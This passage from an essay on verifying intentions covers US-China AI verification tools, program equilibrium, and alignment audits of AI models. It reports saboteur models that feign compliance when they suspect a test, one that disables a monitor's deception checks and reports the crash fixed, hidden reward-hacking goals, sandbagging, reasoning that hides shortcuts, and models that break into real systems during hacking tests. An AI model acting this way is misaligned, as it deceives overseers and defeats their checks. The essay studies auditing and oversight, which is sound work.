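None of these methods has to be perfect if they fail for different reasons. Two such methods that each miss a hidden site half the time would together miss it a quarter of the time. But if the same deep tunnel hides a site from both, adding the second method achieves little.

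### How ready these methods are

The technical methods are much less ready than the human ones.

| Method | What is available | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and data centres | Satellite images, intelligence and ordinary site visits | A complete register and access to sensitive sites |
| Security features in chips | Working versions in some leading chips | Strong protection against tampering, and trust in the manufacturer |
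| Network taps | Mature networking technology | Devices built for the purpose and a reliable way to analyse the traffic |
| Power meters and similar sensors | The basic measuring technology | Accurate models of what declared work should consume |
| A neutral data centre | Small confidential tests | A site that rival governments trust with their secrets |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Precedents from other fields, and little need for new technology | Evidence that they work against a small, loyal team |
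| National intelligence | Agencies already at work | Evidence that governments can share and others can check |

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify rules about the computing done in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues agree that verification may be possible, but warn that a determined state could get around its technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Both assessments date from 2025, and researchers have not since declared the problems solved. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that on 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Amodo's list of such tools includes network taps, power monitors and ways to prove that a computer has erased its data.

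*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, is the joint work of American, Chinese and European researchers. It discusses three complementary approaches, which are oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Presumably, oversight means people examining organisations, proof means cryptographic or similar evidence about the computing, and infrastructure means controls on chips and data centres. The paper says that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. It also discusses how the US and China could develop tools that both trust, which matters because a state has little reason to accept an inspection device designed entirely by its rival.

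### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The two governments have begun to talk about AI risks, but they have not agreed to inspect anything. China announced a new AI dialogue as a result of the May 2026 summit in Beijing. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that Washington had not issued a matching statement.

After Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, visited the White House in September, both governments published accounts of what they had agreed. In its account, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China said in its account that AI must stay under human control. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, observes that the dialogue and the channel have no means of verification or enforcement.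 She considers them confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps to reduce misunderstanding, not arms control.

Each government can check a small part of this for itself, such as whether the other side attends the meetings and answers the line, and the two could hold drills. It can't tell whether a rival has reported every serious incident, since silence could mean nothing happened or that someone decided not to call. Checking is harder still because the two governments have not said clearly what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was also unclear what notice each side would have to give the other.

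In November Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in control of major military decisions involving AI. This extended a 2024 agreement between the two countries about decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the new agreement would work.

The November statement would be very hard to verify. An inspector would need access to military command systems, which a government would be very reluctant to show a rival. Even then, the inspector might see an officer approve a strike without knowing whether the officer had weighed the decision or just accepted the computer's recommendation. A software update could also remove the officer's role soon after the inspector left. Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain only partly verifiable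 even after five years of work.

A government that wants to be believed could start with a narrower step, without waiting for a treaty. Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, describe "demonstrative verification", in which a state sets out a detailed procedure, uses open data and perhaps invites independent observers to confirm that it is keeping its word. For example, the United States or China could open one civilian data centre and let foreign engineers try to deceive its monitoring equipment. A successful trial would reveal nothing about hidden sites elsewhere, but it would give both countries tested equipment to negotiate over.

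## Whether an AI model's intentions can be verified

Inspectors cannot read a government's plans. But two parties might be able to check each other's intentions directly if they handed their decisions to computer programs that could read each other's instructions. Game theorists have worked out what would follow, and their results are a useful best case to compare with today's AI models.

### Agents that read each other's code

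In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) applied this idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. In one of his examples, two computer users decide whether to share their spare disk space. Suppose each scores 3 if both share and 1 if neither does. If only one shares, that user scores 0 and the other scores 5. When they choose separately and play only once, neither shares, because a user who refuses scores 5 instead of 3 if the other shares, and 1 instead of 0 if the other doesn't.

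Now suppose each user submits a program to make the choice, and the programs can read each other's text first. Tennenholtz's program shares if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise refuses. If both users submit it, the texts match and both score 3. If one user submits a different program, the other's program refuses, and the user who switched scores at most 1. Neither user gains by switching, so the two programs form a *program equilibrium*.

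Tennenholtz also proved more generally that, for any number of players, programs of this kind can support any outcome the game allows, provided each player gets at least as much as it could secure while the others were punishing it. This would solve the commitment problem in the oilfield example. If both states gave all four periods' decisions to programs that neither could replace, the declining state could read the rising state's promise in the code.

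Requiring an exact match makes cooperation fragile, because one extra space in the text would lead to a refusal. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used the logic of mathematical proof to design programs that can cooperate with programs unlike themselves, but never with one that refuses. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that cooperates unconditionally with some small probability and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it. The small probability stops two such programs from simulating each other forever, but it also makes them slightly exploitable. At 5 per cent, a user who always refuses averages 1.2, still much less than the 3 from cooperating.

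### Revealing a secret on conditions

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extended program equilibrium to players with secrets. In its main example, two countries dispute territory. The first does not know whether the second has a strong army, so it may offer too little, and the second would then fight if it were strong. The second could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point.

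Suppose one country would gain 10 from a sneak attack on the right place in a second country and lose 15 from an attack on the wrong one. With even odds of guessing correctly, it would lose 2.5 on average, so it does not attack. An inspection would show it the right place, so the second country keeps inspectors out, and a war that inspections might have prevented may go ahead. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in arms control.

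In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each side submits a program that reveals its private information only to a program that will do the same and then keep to the agreed division, which here would rule out the sneak attack. A side that submits any other program learns nothing and faces punishment. They prove that the sides can then reach any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither can do better without the other doing worse, as long as each expects at least what it would get under punishment.

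This result depends on each side running the same code it shows. A government could publish a peaceful program and run a different one, which DiGiovanni and Clifton list among the practical obstacles. Another is that the side that shows its code first may reveal secrets in it. They suggest letting copies of the programs inspect each other inside a sealed system that releases only their decisions, much like the neutral data centre in proposals for verifying AI agreements.

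Someone must also understand the code. Tennenholtz's program is easy to understand because it only compares two texts, and its author knows what it will do. But the developer of a modern AI model cannot tell from the weights how the model will act. Two developers could confirm that they hold identical files without knowing whether either copy would keep an agreement. DiGiovanni and Clifton accept that no current AI system or human institution is as transparent as their theory requires.

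Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, doubts that greater intelligence would be enough to make an AI's intentions verifiable. Researchers have mapped all 302 neurons of a small worm, *C. elegans*, and still cannot explain most of what it does. Even a perfectly readable agent might have secretly changed something in its surroundings before anyone inspected it. Leskelä does think advanced systems might redesign themselves to be readable if that brought them better bargains. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), language models in early experiments both cooperated and deceived when they could read each other's programs.

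### What a model's intention could be

In Tennenholtz's game, a player's intention is the text of its program. A trained model has no such text, so researchers have to infer what it would do from its behaviour, its written reasoning and its internal activity.

Some of what researchers look for is only a tendency, such as flattering most users, which anyone can measure by counting. A goal is harder to establish because it has to explain behaviour in many situations and predict it in new ones. The answer to what a model intends may also depend on who is asking. Researchers built one test model that gives only praise to people who work at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else, so there may be no single answer for that model.

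A model can also do harm without a harmful goal. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. A break-in is weaker evidence of bad intentions if the model believed it was an exercise than if it knew it was real, so investigators have to work out what the model believed before they can weigh the evidence.

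### Why good behaviour in a test is weak evidence

A trustworthy model behaves well in a test, but a model with a harmful goal may do the same if it recognises that it is being tested. The two models are then pooling, meaning that their behaviour doesn't reveal which is which, just as peaceful and aggressive neighbours can't be told apart when both promise peace.

Suppose 5 per cent of models have a harmful goal, and a test that stages an opportunity to do harm exposes 90 per cent of them if they believe the opportunity is real. Of 2,000 models, 100 have the goal, and 10 of those pass. The other 1,900 all pass too, so a model that passes has about a 0.5 per cent chance of having the goal. But if harmful models recognise the test 80 per cent of the time and then behave well, the test exposes only 18 of the 100. A model that passes then has a 4.1 per cent chance of having the goal, only slightly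 below the original 5 per cent.

In an experiment reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained a model to sabotage Anthropic. In one staged conversation, an employee ordered it to release another AI system without permission. The model reasoned privately that if this was a test, refusing would make it look compliant and might win it more freedom for sabotage later. It then looked up the employee's supposed authorisation, found that it did not exist and refused, which would have seemed exemplary to anyone who saw only the refusal.

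Models can also perform below their ability on capability tests, which researchers call *sandbagging*. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which auditors could not identify sandbagging models just by sending them prompts and reading the replies. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to judge a model by its capability instead of its intentions. Unlike a tank that a government hides, a model under test produces the evidence about its own ability and can distort it.

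### The blind audit of 2025

An *alignment audit* is an investigation into whether a model has goals or habits that its ordinary behaviour does not show. To find out how well audits work, researchers need a model whose hidden goal they already know, so Samuel Marks and colleagues built one in 2025.

During training, an automatic scoring system often rates a model's answers, and the model learns to give answers that score well. Marks and colleagues trained their model on documents describing 52 supposed flaws in such a system, including higher scores for answers that recommend films or use needless decimal places. The model learned to exploit the flaws, and further training taught it to hide this. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the procedure with a model that anyone can download. That model also exploited flaws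 that its later training had left out, which suggests it had learned a general goal rather than a list of separate habits.

Four teams then investigated the original model without knowing its goal, and three found it. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts and read its replies.

The difference in access probably mattered, although one unsuccessful team is thin evidence. Access to the training data was an unusually large advantage because the goal came from documents written to plant it. A goal that arose naturally might not leave such obvious evidence. In the replication, simple external tests found nothing once the model had learned concealment. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity that appeared when the model exploited a flaw, but they could not say whether an audit team would have worked out the goal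 from it.

### Three saboteurs and two harmless models

Treutlein and colleagues ran a test closer to the audits that Anthropic conducts before releasing a model. They prepared five models, three of which had learned to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one of the three disabled the monitor's checks for deception and reported that the problem was fixed.

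An automated auditor held about 2,100 staged conversations with the models, based on some 700 starting instructions. A human researcher then had two hours to review the results. He identified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each harmless model. Guessing by coin toss would get all five right once in 32 tries, so this was unlikely to be luck.

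The automated auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs by itself. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but their average scores did not stand out because all five models misbehaved in more ordinary ways. The human found those two by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train these saboteurs to hide from an audit. The experiment shows that Anthropic could probably catch a model that sabotages its work carelessly, but a careful saboteur, the kind people worry about most, would be harder to catch.

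### AuditBench

Human audits are expensive, and people cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. AuditBench therefore uses an AI system as the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models for it, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to admit to the behaviour. One model quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another tries to make users emotionally attached to it.

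The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,600 audits. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool, which had a second AI system write many varied prompts, raised this to 58 per cent. How the researchers had trained the audited model mattered just as much. Averaged across the tools, the auditor succeeded 51 per cent of the time against the easiest group of models and 22 per cent against the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points, and most did worse.

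Tools for looking inside the models helped only a little. They raised the success rate from 40 to 47 per cent in the easiest group, but lowered it slightly for models with stronger training against confession. Occasionally they worked very well. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and a tool that describes internal activity in words revealed this in 14 of 16 audits, compared with 1 of 16 for ordinary conversation. Two methods that used only prompts revealed it in 15.

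Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the auditor. Sometimes the auditor hardly used the tool or drew the wrong conclusion from the evidence. One tool, which alters a model's internal activity to encourage honesty, made models report faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time on these. With that tool, the auditor's success rate fell to 22 per cent.

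A stronger auditor would presumably do better. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one agent uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours in a different set of models. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually, because narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of the model. The figures could therefore be too low or too high.

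### What a clean audit proves

Suppose again that 5 per cent of models have a hidden goal, and that an audit finds one 75 per cent of the time, the rate for the four teams in 2025. Of 2,000 models, 100 have a hidden goal and the audit misses 25. If it never raises a false alarm, the other 1,900 models also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 25 in 1,925 chance of having a hidden goal, or about 1.3 per cent. The table repeats the calculation with other detection rates.

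| Chance of finding a hidden goal | Where the rate comes from | Chance of a hidden goal after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | Three of the four teams in 2025 | 1.3% |
| 58% | The best tool in AuditBench | 2.2% |
| 22% | The hardest models in AuditBench | 3.9% |
| 0% | A goal that escapes every method | 5% |

An overseer who would restrict a model at a 2 per cent risk could ease restrictions only in the first case, which rests on the least data. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 19 to 99 per cent. The AuditBench rates come from far more audits, but its auditor had ten guesses and knew there was something to find, whereas a real auditor has to be able to conclude that nothing is there.

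All of these rates also come from goals that researchers planted. Nobody knows whether they hold for goals that arise by accident in ordinary training, and measuring that would seem to require first finding many such goals. Repeating the audit may not help either. If no available method can detect some goals, the chance of missing a goal will never fall below a certain level, just as it couldn't for secret sites that no inspector could reach.

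False alarms reduce the value of a positive result. If the audit also flagged 10 per cent of the harmless models, it would flag 190 of them along with 75 real cases, and only 28 per cent of the flagged models would have a hidden goal. That may be good enough for a developer who can investigate further before release, but it would be a poor basis for a public accusation.

### Reading a model's reasoning

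Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it. The saboteur's refusal exposed it in this way. Access to this reasoning looks like a large advantage over anything available between states, since reading a neighbour's private deliberations would settle much of the argument between Rosato and his critics.

Reading a model's written reasoning can help verify its intentions only while the model writes down what it is doing. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. Suppose it mentioned 90 of every 100 shortcuts before the penalty, and afterwards takes as many but mentions only 40. The drop in mentions could easily be mistaken for an improvement, but someone reading the reasoning now misses 60 shortcuts in every 100 instead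 of 10.

A developer can avoid training away evidence of a model's bad intentions by never penalising what the model writes in its reasoning, though it then has to leave some unpleasant reasoning alone in order to keep seeing it. Outsiders may not know how the developer trained the model. If the model's reasoning looks clean, they can't tell from the text alone whether the model is well behaved or the developer trained the evidence away.

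Written reasoning may become less informative even without such a penalty. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The alternative is *interpretability* research, which tries to explain the activity inside the model. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to aim for a complete account of how a model works, but that has proved difficult. In December 2026 Lindsey announced a shift towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as catching bad behaviour that a model does not write about and tracing its causes. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

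Lindsey also reports that tools for translating a model's internal activity into text are proving workable, and that Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on them. But the team does not think they are reliable enough to be the main defence. The complete understanding that program equilibrium would need is therefore some way off, and two of the leading groups in the field have stopped making it their main aim.

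### METR's judgement by capability

Anthropic has argued that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that the developer did not want. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They relied less on Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train the models well, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

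The reviewers could not establish that the intent in Singer's formula was close to zero, so they judged by capability, as observers do with states.

In the misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also starts with capability. It first claims that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", and then makes claims about what they are inclined to do. The limitations it lists include the possibilities that these capabilities may be stronger, and that its models may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

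Those limitations matter because judging a threat by capability requires a trustworthy measure of capability. If a model might be sandbagging, an observer is uncertain about both factors in the formula and cannot set even an upper limit on the threat. This worry is probably modest for the models of July 2026, since underperforming consistently without anyone noticing takes considerable skill. Both this worry and the original threat become harder to dismiss as models improve.

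The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal version of the report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and they kept all their conclusions. METR had much wider access to private data for a second review, but that review covered a different risk, that AI will speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

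If the reassurance depends on a model's limited capability, it may not last long. A government that feels safe because its neighbour has few tanks has to keep counting them. By December Anthropic had a newer model, Mythos 5.2, and METR's verdict on the July models did not automatically apply to it.

### Advantages that no spy has

There is still good reason to think people will learn to judge a model's intentions better than governments have ever judged each other's, partly because overseers can rerun a situation with copies of a model as often as they like. If the model misbehaves in an average of one run in 1,000, 3,000 runs have a 95 per cent chance of showing it at least once.

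Running the same test many times has already revealed disturbing behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did then. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. Because this happened in about a fifth of the runs, it is harder to dismiss as a freak accident than a single case would be, and investigators can compare those runs with the other 34.

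Overseers can also practise by building a model with a known secret plan and testing whether auditors find it, which is roughly what Treutlein and colleagues did with their saboteurs. Intelligence agencies cannot test their analysts this way, because they cannot create a country with a known secret plan. Many of the AI audits gave disappointing results, but researchers now know which methods failed on which models and can try to improve those methods.

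A trained model's weights also stay the same until somebody retrains it, whereas Rosato and Jervis both stress that a peaceful government may change its mind or lose power. This stability has limited value, because a model with the same weights can behave very differently in a new situation, and developers replace their models every few months. But an overseer who finds a dangerous tendency can keep studying it in the same weights.

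The trade-off between transparency and security also largely disappears for a model's developer. A state may refuse inspectors for fear of exposing its defences, but a developer already has the model's weights and can inspect them without the model's consent. The trade-off remains for outside inspection, since a developer that shares the weights with a government or an auditor risks losing valuable secrets. The 2025 audit suggests that access matters, because the only team that failed was the one without the weights and training data.

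The main weakness in the case for optimism is that overseers can rerun a model only in situations they think of. A model that would betray them in one rare circumstance could behave perfectly in a million others, and a capable model might notice when a situation is staged. Records of real use help because nobody has to invent the situations, but only if someone searches the records well.

After the four break-ins during hacking tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no further incidents as serious. It would be hard to search a government's conduct so thoroughly. But Anthropic's first search had covered only about 141,000 records and found three of the four incidents. While assembling material to share with METR, the company discovered that it had missed a set of records.

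## What AI developers disclose about models they hold back, and how others respond

Overseers who doubt a model's intentions can examine the model. People outside the model's developer usually can't, and they may not know the model exists unless the developer tells them. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public.

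### Mythos Preview from April to October 2026

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

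Anthropic shared the model through Project Glasswing, a programme for repairing such flaws before attackers could use them. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. It hoped to offer models this capable to everyone once it had better safeguards.

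Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access to the withheld model through one of Anthropic's vendors. It also argues that restricting release provides only temporary protection, since Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American models within months.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI models. The order directed national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability and to design a process for developers to volunteer unreleased models for review, as Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*.

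Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the newer models it had just launched. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the danger, but officials seemed worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

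Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a more alarming account, in which Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's stronger model. Outsiders had no good way to choose between the two accounts because the government had published neither the order nor its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out.

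*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) reports that the department withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days. In return, according to DW, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to do this or if circumstances changed.

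In August Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Chinese officials were increasingly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos model (relayed in The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*). They saw it as a potential offensive cyber weapon and resented Anthropic's refusal to let China use it even for ordinary purposes. They were preparing possible responses, including sanctions and restrictions on American AI companies, in case Washington acted first.

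By October, six months after the first announcement, security professionals could apply to Anthropic for a later version, Mythos 5.1, and get access if they passed its checks. Access had started with about 50 chosen organisations. Chinese companies still could not apply, because Anthropic does not operate in China.

### What each government and company was afraid of

Anthropic, the US government and the Chinese government all treated Mythos as dangerous, but they were not worried about the same people.

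Anthropic was worried about its users, because a request to find a flaw in a banking program looks much the same whether it comes from the bank or from a thief. A developer that releases a model that can find such flaws to everyone must either trust every user or block a lot of honest work. The problem is similar in biology. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's September 2026 analysis *Trump-Xi Summit* describes how Anthropic tried to judge the intentions of people asking about dangerous pathogens. The company looked at the pathogen, the user's country and institution, and whether the user was hiding their identity or location. In one case Claude still supplied information that could have contributed to a weapon, partly because the research was explicitly about weakening a pathogen.

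Unverifiable intentions therefore explain Anthropic's decision quite well, but the intentions were its customers' and not its own.

The Commerce Department also seems to have been worried about third parties. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as basing the withdrawal of the restrictions on an evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach the wrong hands. Just Security noted speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Defense Department had labelled a supply chain risk earlier in the year. But on 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which would be odd if the government were acting only out of hostility to Anthropic.

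The Chinese reaction is the closest to the older argument about capability in reserve. Chinese officials could not know what the United States would do with a model that finds flaws in every major operating system, even if Anthropic had made them a promise. But some of what looks like worst-case thinking about unknown intentions was a fair reading of stated intentions. Amodei had called China's ruling party "the most capable threat" among authoritarian governments, and the Glasswing announcement argued that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI.

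Exclusion can also do harm without any attack. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translates an assessment by China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC, who pointed out that Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals use much of the same software in which Mythos had found flaws. Glasswing partners could learn about those flaws early and repair them, while Chinese companies had to find them on their own and would be exposed for longer to anyone else who found them.

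Anthropic had also left out most of America's European allies, and Just Security reports that they were asking why a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security. So exclusion is enough to cause resentment. But the talk of an offensive weapon came from Beijing, which had worse relations with Washington and much more reason than the Europeans to expect an American cyberattack. This fits Wendt's comparison of British and North Korean warheads.

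Commercial rivalry is harder to separate from the rest. Losing access to the best model hurts Chinese technology companies even if nobody plans an attack, and the IDC analysts expected the gap in security technology to widen. But if the officials mainly wanted to protect those companies, penalizing Anthropic would be a strange choice, because it has little business in China to lose.

Others suspected that the claims of danger were advertising. Founder Park, a Chinese outlet for entrepreneurs, imagined Amodei selling protection to companies that shared Anthropic's values and remarked that "collecting protection money makes money too". Another Chinese commentator thought the launch reflected both real concern about safety and an attempt to show pricing power. That seems about right, since a true warning can also help sales.

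There is strong evidence that the warning was true. AISI tested the model independently and called its hacking ability a "step up" from other leading models. The maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux repaired the flaws that Anthropic described. Willison (2026), an independent developer, supported the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*.

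Anthropic also supported its claims about unrepaired flaws by publishing a *cryptographic hash* (a digital fingerprint like those proposed for checking data centres) of each flaw's description. After a flaw is repaired, Anthropic can publish the description, and a matching hash would show that it had written the description by April. But hashes cannot show that Anthropic disclosed every flaw the model found. IAEA inspectors in South Africa faced the same problem, because a correct declaration is not necessarily complete.

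The evidence about what Chinese officials really thought is the weakest here. It reached the public second-hand, a few weeks before Xi was due to visit Washington, when officials who wanted concessions had a reason to sound alarmed. The United States could learn more about their concerns by giving Chinese hospitals and power companies the same early warnings that Glasswing partners receive. The alarm should fade if officials mainly resent being excluded, but if they fear an attack, it should fade only as far as the warnings help them fix the vulnerabilities an attacker would use.

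### How candour can raise trust and alarm at once

In a Nuclear Threat Initiative analysis, Nathan Paxton considers how China might view being excluded from the gains from AI. He draws on Jervis's argument that leaders act on their interpretation of ambiguous signals, and that suspicion in one area of a rivalry spreads to others. Prominent Americans were calling for this exclusion, and some leading figures gave AI a 10 to 25 per cent chance of ending humanity. Paxton thinks China might see its exclusion from such a technology as a threat despite any reassurance, and might even revise its view of American intentions about biological weapons.

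Paxton offers this as a possibility, without evidence that Chinese officials have connected AI with biological weapons. The August report gives this some support because it describes officials who were afraid of the model and angry at being refused access to it.

Under Singer's formula, an honest announcement can increase the perceived threat. Suppose a foreign official rates a company's ability to harm her country at 20 out of 100 and its hostile intent at 0.3, which multiply to a threat of 6. The company then reveals a powerful new model. She raises her estimate of its capability to 80 but lowers her estimate of its intent to 0.1 because it was honest. The threat rises to 8, even though she trusts the company more.

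A partner that hears the same announcement but has access to the model might make the same revisions and then use the model to repair half of its own weaknesses. If that halves the harm the company could do to the partner, the threat falls to 4.

Candour can also harm the developer. The April announcement helped bring about the June executive order, and Anthropic had to switch off its two best models within days of that order. A rival might conclude that saying nothing is safer.

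Silence becomes harder to interpret when developers fear that disclosing a dangerous model will bring restrictions. Suppose 40 of 100 developers have a dangerous unreleased model and 30 of them admit it. Of the 70 that stay silent, 10 have one, or about 14 per cent. If the fear of restrictions persuades 20 of the 30 to stay silent too, 30 of the 90 silent developers have one, or about 33 per cent. Every silent developer then looks more suspicious, including the 60 that have no such model. This is a good argument for making disclosure compulsory.

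### Models that stay inside the company

Developers continued to hold models back after April. Google limited the release of Gemini 4 Argon in the autumn. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than any they had released. More than two dozen unnamed sources described internal debates in which some people wanted to keep the strongest models for internal use only, and others thought the companies should stop training new models altogether.

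Unnamed sources can exaggerate, and employees who want their company to slow down have a reason to talk to reporters, but some of the evidence was already public. An unreleased version of Claude had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Unreleased models had also caused several serious security incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

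An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility also covers training and its own use of its models. Comparisons with weapons can obscure this, because a stored warhead does nothing until someone fires it, while a model withheld from the public may be writing the company's software and helping to design its next model. Withholding a model protects the public from other people's misuse of it, but the model could still misbehave inside the company, someone could steal it, and the public remains exposed to the company's own decisions.

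### What system cards, risk reports and filings leave out

A *system card* is a report that a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety test results. Anthropic published one for Mythos Preview even though most readers could not use the model, so outsiders could learn a good deal about it. But a system card covers only the model the developer chooses to disclose, so outsiders can't use it to rule out that the developer has a stronger one.

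Anthropic's risk report assesses the danger from the company's models as a group, including from their internal use. The public version leaves out sensitive material. METR's reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Filings for investors can include details about internal use that a system card doesn't. In October 2026, before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions the month before, Infobae reported. Investors can sue over a misleading filing, so it deserves more weight than a blog post. But a filing is meant to help people decide whether to buy shares, so a danger to everyone else belongs in it mainly if that danger could also cost the company money.

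### State laws and the federal framework

State laws now require some of this disclosure. Most of the requirements apply to the largest developers, and New York's law uses a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue.

| Rule | Starts | What developers must do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and respect protections for whistleblowers | The public sees little about models in internal use |
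| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Fines reach only $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Meet similar requirements, with annual independent audits from 2028 | The first audits are more than a year away |
| Federal framework | August 2026 | Nothing compulsory, but they may show the government a model up to 30 days before release | The government has not published it |

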